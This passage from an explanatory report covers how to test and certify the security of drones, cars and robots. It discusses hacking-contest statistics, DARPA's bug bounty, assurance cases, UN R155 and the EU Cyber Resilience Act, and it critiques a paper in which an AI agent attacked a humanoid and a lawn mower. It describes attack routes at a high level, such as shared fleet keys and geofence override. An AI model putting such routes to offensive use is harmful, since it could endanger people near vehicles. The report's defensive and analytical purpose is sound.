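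The number of flaws found rose by 55%, but that doesn't mean cars became 55% easier to attack. The 2026 contest had a record 73 entries, according to *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, published by the organiser, Zero Day Initiative. Zero Day Initiative also changed the targets, as it had announced in *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025). More people looking in different places will find more flaws even if the products haven't changed, and researchers spend their time where the prizes justify it.

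Failures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Childs reports that five of the 30 entries on the first day in 2026 ran out of time. Some of those attacks might have worked with another hour.

Duplicates are more informative, because an owner can use them to estimate how many flaws remain. On the last day of the 2026 contest, 7 of the 13 entries that Childs lists used at least one flaw that was already known or that another contestant had used. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the drone, a second team working separately finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. The two teams found 25 between them, leaving about five. The real number remaining is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones.

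### Why an entertainment system isn't the brakes

A report that someone "hacked a car" at the Pwn2Own hacking contest may mean only that they ran a program on its entertainment system. To affect the brakes, they would still have to get a message past any gateway and onto the right bus, and the brake controller would have to act on it.

VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Gears Up* lists Tesla's entertainment system, gateway and Autopilot as separate targets in the hacking contest. According to the Zero Day Initiative rules, contestants attack a set of the car's electronics on a bench, and the prize depends on where their final program runs.

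The prizes give a rough idea of the difference in difficulty. Before the 2026 contest, SecurityWeek reported that an extra $100,000 was on offer for arbitrary control of a Tesla's CAN bus, compared with up to $20,000 for an attack in the entertainment-system category. The largest single reward was $60,000, for an attack on a charger, according to SecurityWeek's *Infotainment, EV Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $1M at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026), so nobody can have won the $100,000. That may only mean that few people tried or that someone with a working attack preferred to keep it.

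Many of the entertainment units in the contest are sold separately for people to fit in older cars, so the contest can't show which gateway, if any, would separate such a unit from the brakes. In the Jeep, Miller and Valasek did get from the entertainment system to the brakes.

A charger is further from the brakes because it isn't part of the car. An intruder in the charger can interrupt charging, and some contestants also altered the signals it sends through its connector. To reach the brakes, the intruder would first have to exploit the controller behind the car's charging port. A fleet owner should treat a flaw in an entertainment system or charger as a possible foothold and use an assumed-breach test to find out what an intruder could reach from there.

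### DARPA's public test of secure processors

In 2020, DARPA invited the public to attack experimental processors whose hardware was designed to stop common software attacks, such as buffer overflows. It ran the test as a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on it between July and October and found 10 flaws, seven critical and three high-severity, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021).

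The organisers supplied programs with flaws that attackers could exploit on an ordinary processor. Most of the reports came instead from researchers who wrote their own programs to disprove the designers' security claims. The drone's owner could copy this approach by giving testers a claim to disprove, such as "nothing in the camera partition can read the radio key", as well as a list of attacks to try.

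The effort averaged 1,300 hours per flaw, but it was spread over many researchers, who each spent about 22 hours on average, or roughly three working days. A well-funded attacker could put a team on one processor for a year.

The bounty tested only part of one layer. The researchers attacked emulated processors over the internet, so they couldn't measure a chip's power use or disturb it with electrical pulses. Most of the critical flaws came from the way the hardware, its firmware and the operating system worked together. A processor that does well when tested alone could therefore still be vulnerable in a finished drone.

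The researchers confirmed four fixes during the contest, or three according to a separate DARPA page. DARPA concluded that the hardware was "quite effective" against the types of attack it was designed to stop. The results support that claim, but they don't show that a drone with such a processor would be safe.

### What a run of failed attacks can prove

In the assumed-breach test, the drone stopped 200 attempts to cross the geofence. That doesn't prove that attempt 201 would fail.

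Doctors have the same problem when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends using about 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the probability of something that hasn't happened in *n* cases.

The formula comes from asking how high the probability could be before a run of failures became implausible. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the bound:

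(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Attacks, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Thirty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate as high as 10%. Even the 1.5% bound from 200 failures isn't very reassuring, since an attacker with a 1.5% chance per attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 200.

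The formula works well for random events. If an engineer starts the safety computer's landing program from 3,000 randomly chosen positions and speeds, and it works every time, the failure rate for that range of conditions is probably below 0.1%. This estimate doesn't apply to conditions outside that range, such as stronger winds.

Attackers learn, which violates the formula's assumptions. Suppose a team tries to break into the drone once a day, fails for 40 days while it works out the message format, and succeeds every time after that. An owner who stopped the test after 30 days would calculate a success rate of at most 10% a day. From day 41 the real rate would be 100%, and the team could also start attacking the other drones.

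Testers don't choose attacks at random, either. If they try 300 versions of one trick, they learn little about any other, so the 1% bound would be far too optimistic. For human attackers, it is better to report the methods they tried and how much effort they made without success, as in the test from outside.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much they can tell an owner about whether a defence works.

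| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine-checked proofs | A stated property holds for every possible input | The assumptions or the specification may be wrong | seL4's proofs of isolation |
| 2. Independent red-team trials | Skilled people failed, or succeeded, after a known effort | The testers have limited time and may miss a route | Six weeks of attacks on the Little Bird |
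| 3. Laboratory demonstrations | A technique works under chosen conditions | Its designers often choose the attacks | SAVIOR's detection of false sensor readings |
| 4. Incident records | Real attackers used a method and caused harm | Nobody records most of the attacks that a defence stops | Triton's attack on safety controllers |
| 5. Vendors' claims | What the maker expects the product to do | The maker wants to sell it | "Military-grade security" in a brochure |

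The order of the table depends on the question. Incident records are the best evidence of what attackers do, so an owner deciding which attacks to plan for should start with them. A proof of a property the owner doesn't need can be less useful than a red-team trial. A vendor's claim ranks higher if the vendor publishes the test and lets someone independent repeat it.

Several promising techniques have so far been tested only in the laboratory or in simulation, including most of the detectors that compare sensor readings with a physical model, the very frequent restarts of flight controllers, and the methods that recognise a CAN controller by its clock. CaMeL and its successors have done well on sets of office tasks, but the published results don't come from months of ordinary use against real attackers. Run-time monitors have been used more in practice, since Auto GCAS is in service on fighter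 aircraft. But Auto GCAS protects against accidental crashes, so its record doesn't show how well a monitor resists an intruder.

No published study appears to compare break-in rates for hardened and unhardened vehicles, drones or robots in the field. The tests on the Little Bird before and after its retrofit come closest, but they involved one type of helicopter and attackers whom DARPA had hired. Google's figures for Android come from products in everyday use, but they are counts of bugs in phones, not of break-ins to autonomous systems.

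A field comparison would need a very large number of machines. Suppose attackers break into 1 in 1,000 ordinary drones a year, and hardening halves that rate. With 1,000 drones in each group, researchers would expect an average of one break-in a year among the ordinary drones and 0.5 among the hardened ones, too few to show a difference. To have an 80% chance of confirming the difference by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 47,000 drones in each group for a year. Even that many might not be enough if all the drones in a group shared a flaw, because the break-ins would then not be independent.

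Comparing break-ins on hardened and ordinary drones could also mislead. Owners who pay for hardening may take more care in other ways, which would make hardening look more effective than it is. But hardened drones with better detectors would reveal break-ins that go unnoticed on ordinary ones, so they might appear to be broken into more often.

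## Judging whether the defences are good enough

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the example drone may fly over an open road. No single test result is enough to decide this, because each test covers one part of the drone. An assurance case combines the results into one argument, so a reader can see which evidence supports each conclusion and where evidence is missing.

### How to build an assurance case

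The engineer starts with a top claim about a specific software version, use, set of attackers and time period. "The drone is secure" is too vague because no test could prove it wrong. The engineer then divides the top claim into smaller claims that evidence can settle. For an autonomous machine, these are usually about keeping attackers out, containing a break-in, moving safely and recovering.

Each supporting claim needs evidence and a reason the evidence is relevant. For example, seL4's proofs support a claim about containment only if the drone uses a processor and settings that the proofs cover. Each claim also needs a list of defeaters, which are findings that would show it to be false.

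The engineer should write down the defeaters before collecting evidence, because people who expect a machine to be safe tend to look for confirmation. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case, an assurance case about accidents, had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

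### The example drone's case

Suppose the owner has fixed the problems found in the assumed-breach test and repeated the tests. The top claim is that drones running version 9 can inspect bridges over open roads for the next 12 months without an unacceptable risk that an attacker injures someone. The claim covers the attackers the owner planned for, a criminal group with AI tools, one stolen password and possibly one compromised supplier. The results are invented.

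| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry: a foothold takes more than 30 tester-days | Two testers found no way in after 30 tester-days, but did find a flaw the owner had planted | A cheaper route; a key that two drones share | Holds |
| Containment: an intruder in the camera or Wi-Fi partition, or with one employee's password, can't command the motors or the whole fleet | seL4's proofs; a ten-day assumed-breach test | A connection missing from the design documents; a camera that can write directly into the kernel's memory | Holds |
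| Safe movement: the drone stays inside the geofence and lands away from traffic | 200 attacks without a geofence crossing; 60 forced landings beside a closed road | A landing on the carriageway | Fails: three landings on the carriageway |
| Recovery: staff notice an intruder within an hour and return the drone to service within four hours | Repeated tests, with a second technician trained to issue keys | A missed intrusion; a slow drill | Holds |

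In the forced landings, the engineer sent the drone a false navigation signal while it was above the road. The drone should have moved to the verge before landing, but a crosswind carried it back over the road in three of the tests (5%). An attacker who forced down 20 drones could expect one of them to land in traffic.

The other three claims can't make up for this failure, because safe movement is the only protection against a false navigation signal. The defences against entry and the partitions don't stop such a signal, and recovery begins after the drone has landed.

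The owner therefore withdraws the claim about open roads. The drones may inspect a bridge only while the road beneath it is closed, but they can keep working on power lines in open country. To restore the claim, the engineer has to improve the landing program and then complete 300 forced landings in varied winds, with none ending on the carriageway. By the 3/*n* rule, that would put the failure rate below about 1%. At five minutes each, the landings would take 25 hours.

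### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The owner's earlier calculations compared the cost of each defence with the owner's losses. But people under the bridge also bear some of the risk, and nobody has asked whether they accept it. Public authorities therefore set limits for many dangerous activities. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that a member of the public should normally have to tolerate from an industrial activity, and about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

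These limits apply to each person, so an average can hide a risk that is too high for one of them. Suppose the fleet has a 0.2% chance each year of hitting someone because of an attack, and every hit is fatal. Shared equally among 100,000 people, that is a risk of 1 in 50 million each. But if a man runs a kiosk under one bridge, and a tenth of the time the drones spend above people is above him alone, his risk is about 1 in 5,000. The fleet's owner would have to inspect that bridge while the kiosk is closed.

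The same machine may be subject to several sets of rules. An aviation authority may decide whether a drone can fly over people, while a cybersecurity law may govern how its maker handles security flaws. Within the company, the person who accepts the remaining risk should have the power to ground the fleet, and the sales manager shouldn't decide that person's bonus.

### Rules for road vehicles

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling new cars, vans, lorries and buses in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. The United States does not apply it. EUR-Lex's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the EU's published copy, requires two separate decisions. An authority certifies the manufacturer's cyber security management system, meaning its procedures for handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. This certificate lasts at most three years. The authority also approves each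 type of vehicle after checking documents and testing a sample of the security measures.

The regulation covers both making break-ins harder and limiting the damage they do. According to a copy of the conditions published by the Secure Controls Framework, the authority checks that the manufacturer has designed suitable security measures into the vehicle and can detect and respond to attacks. But the regulation sets no numerical limit on how far an intruder may get. A manufacturer that wants to know whether an intruder who has broken into the radio could reach the brakes has to write its own pass conditions.

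ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how engineers can do this work. It includes the threat analysis and risk assessment that carmakers use to rate attack paths, and it covers a vehicle from the first design until the end of support. It also requires a "cybersecurity case", which is another name for an assurance case. The standard doesn't prescribe particular defences, so two companies could follow it and build cars with very different defences.

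The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers often use it to build the management system that the regulation requires. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from VicOne, which sells vehicle security products, advises manufacturers to update the risk assessment as new flaws emerge.

Only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under the regulation, and they must show how they manage the risks their suppliers introduce, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. It is less clear who supervises a model after production ends, though many cars stay on the road for over a decade after that. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists a formal request for guidance on this question that mentions Regulation 155.

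### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (text on EUR-Lex) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It excludes road vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval law, medical devices, marine equipment, products made exclusively for defence or national security, and products certified under the EU's main aviation regulation. Flying alone doesn't exempt a drone, so its maker has to check whether it has an aviation certificate of this kind. The duties below apply to the example drone on the assumption that it has no such certificate.

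The Act places these duties on the manufacturer, not on a company that only flies the drones. From 11 December 2027, the manufacturer must assess the risks with a view to "preventing incidents and minimising their impact". An annex requires a small attack surface and measures that reduce the effects of an incident. It also bars the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to the risk assessment. The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

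The Act names both goals, but the duties that an authority can check most easily concern flaws and deadlines. None of these duties requires a limit on which parts of a system an intruder can reach.

The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, and it includes products already on the market. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the platform for these notices is running. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines. Suppose the drone's maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the radio program:

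- The maker sends an early warning within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.
- It sends a full notification within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
- It sends a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. If that takes four weeks, the report is due after six.

For a severe incident, such as an intruder in the maker's update system, the final report is due a month after the full notification.

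The time limit for reporting an attack starts when the maker is reasonably certain that it has happened, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026). The maker doesn't have to report a newly discovered flaw if there is no evidence that anyone has exploited it. The maker wouldn't have to report a break-in by the owner's red team either, because the owner gave the team permission.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They will be able to fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's main duties. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act's article on fines isn't among the parts that took effect early, which suggests that a manufacturer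 who reports late may face no fine under the Act before December 2027.

The Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

### When safety and security approval conflict

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", but a fix to the drone's radio program still has to go through four weeks of safety tests.

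Safety and security engineers can also disagree about a single command. Suppose a ground station's key expires while a drone is in the air, and the pilot then orders the drone to land because a rescue helicopter is approaching. A safety engineer would want the drone to land, but a security engineer would want it to reject the order, since a thief with an old key could have sent it.

The two teams can settle such conflicts in advance if they share one assurance case. They might agree that the drone accepts an expired key for one hour, and only for an order to land at a surveyed site. Both teams would have to sign that exception, because it slightly weakens the claim about entry to strengthen the claim about safe movement.

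### The argument of "Certifying Ghosts"

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that a certificate issued on one day says little about the following week. He published the paper in July 2026, and its target is the Cyber Resilience Act. He approves of the Act's decision to require good procedures instead of flawless products, but argues that those procedures work only under four conditions:

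1. People find flaws slowly, so a manufacturer can deal with those that come to light.
2. A manufacturer can know which flaws in a product are exploitable on the day it goes on sale.
3. Attacks are rare enough to stand out.
4. Fixes arrive before most attackers can use a flaw.

AI agents make the first condition harder to meet, but a manufacturer can respond by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the other three no longer hold. An agent could find a hidden flaw a week after the assessment, and the drone would become easy to attack even though nobody had changed it. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification" of the product, so a better attack tool wouldn't trigger one.

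His main evidence is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploit. In data from the tracking site Zero Day Clock, the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. If a flaw is exploited on the day it is disclosed, a four-week test would end long after the attacks began.

Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the data include only exploited flaws, which are under 1% of all published flaws, and that rounding to whole days helps to produce the zero. He adds that most of the fall came before capable AI agents existed, so the agents can't have caused it, though they may make the problem worse.

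He also argues that manufacturers can't reliably choose which flaws to fix first, because nearly half of the fastest-exploited flaws had low scores on EPSS, a common system for predicting whether attackers will exploit a flaw. This argument is less convincing, because the data include no unexploited flaws and so can't show how well EPSS separates them from exploited ones.

Mayoral-Vilches wants regulators to replace the one-time assessment with a continuous one, in which an AI agent keeps attacking and repairing the product under human supervision. Regulators would also reopen certificates when attackers become more capable.

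### Its tests on a humanoid robot and a lawn mower

Mayoral-Vilches supports this proposal with tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii robotic lawn mower. An AI agent attacked each robot as it was, then again with Robot Immune System installed. This product combines a firewall and stricter settings with an AI agent that watches for intruders and blocks them. Alias Robotics, the company he founded, makes both the product and the attacking agent.

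| | Unitree G1 humanoid | Hookii lawn mower |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the unprotected robot | Full control through Bluetooth, using keys that the whole fleet shared | Override of the safety system and geofence, using some of 38 flaws that AI had found |
| Attack objectives completed without the product | 79% | 75% |
| Attack objectives completed with the product | 14% | 8% |
| Time to detection | Under 8 seconds | Under 12 seconds |

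With the product installed, no attack gained full or safety-critical control. That is a large improvement, but an independent team should repeat the tests before a buyer relies on the percentages. Mayoral-Vilches calls the response timings illustrative, and the paper is inconsistent about what happened to the robots. According to the text, they kept operating, but according to the results table, the mower halted safely.

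More importantly, the tests don't show how much the defending agent contributed, because the product added a firewall and stricter settings at the same time. Giving each humanoid its own keys and closing the mower's unprotected maintenance service might have stopped many of the attacks without any AI. A test with three versions of each robot (unprotected, with ordinary fixes, and with ordinary fixes plus the agent) would separate the agent's effect from that of the ordinary fixes.

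The tests also don't measure how protection changes over time, which is the subject of the paper. To measure that, researchers would have to leave the robots in use for months and attack them with each new tool as it appeared.

### The case for certification

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to update the risk assessment during the support period, taking account of flaws they learn about and relevant information from others. If they have reason to believe that a product no longer meets the requirements, they must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. A published attack on the drone's radio could therefore create new duties even if the drone hadn't changed, but Mayoral-Vilches is right that such an attack wouldn't automatically trigger a new conformity assessment.

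An assessment should also catch products like the two robots. Shared keys and an open maintenance service are well-known mistakes that an assessor could find before a sale. The e-rickshaw batteries that accepted commands from strangers' phones had a similar flaw. Even a single assessment of such products would give some protection to buyers who can't examine the software themselves.

A certificate's value also depends on what it certifies. A statement that a system has "no known exploitable vulnerabilities" can become out of date overnight, while a statement that the camera has no connection to the motors stays true until someone changes the wiring or the software, although attackers may still find a new way round that separation. Certificates would therefore stay accurate for longer if assessors gave more weight to containment, which the Act mentions without providing a way to measure it.

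Continuous defence has drawbacks. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that a defending agent adds to the attack surface. The agent would also have wide access to the machine, and if it could change the flight software, the safety approval might no longer apply. For the example drone, the agent could attack a spare in the hangar every night and send its findings to an engineer, without permission to change anything that flies.

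The Commission doesn't have to publish its first full review of the Act until December 2030, so owners who accept even part of the argument in *Certifying Ghosts* will have to write their own rules for reopening a judgement.

### Events that should reopen the judgement

The drone's owner lists these events in the assurance case itself, next to the claims they could defeat.

| Event | Example | Claim to check | What to repeat |
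|---|---|---|---|
| New attack method | Researchers publish a way to confuse the downward camera with a cheap projector | Safe movement | Forced landings with a projector |
| Changed component | The supplier replaces a camera chip with one that can write directly into memory | Containment | The assumed-breach test from the camera |
| Expired key | A drone's key expires during a two-day job at a remote site | Entry and recovery | A check that the drone rejects the old key, flies home and accepts a new one |
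| Failed drill | Staff take nine hours to return a drone to service | Recovery | The drill, after finding the cause |
| Changed use | A customer wants inspections at night | All four | Any test whose result depends on light |
| Break-in elsewhere | Another company reports an intruder in the same model | Entry | A search for the same signs on every drone |

Most of these events require only a few tests. If the camera chip changes, the engineer doesn't need to repeat 300 landings unless the new chip affects how the drone sees the ground. The whole case also expires after 12 months, in case something changes that nobody thought to list.

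Each event needs a named person to watch for it. The purchasing manager might hear about a new chip months before the engineer does, and might not know that it matters. The owner also sets a deadline of two working days to decide whether the affected claim still holds. Until that decision is made, the drones may do only the jobs that don't depend on the claim.
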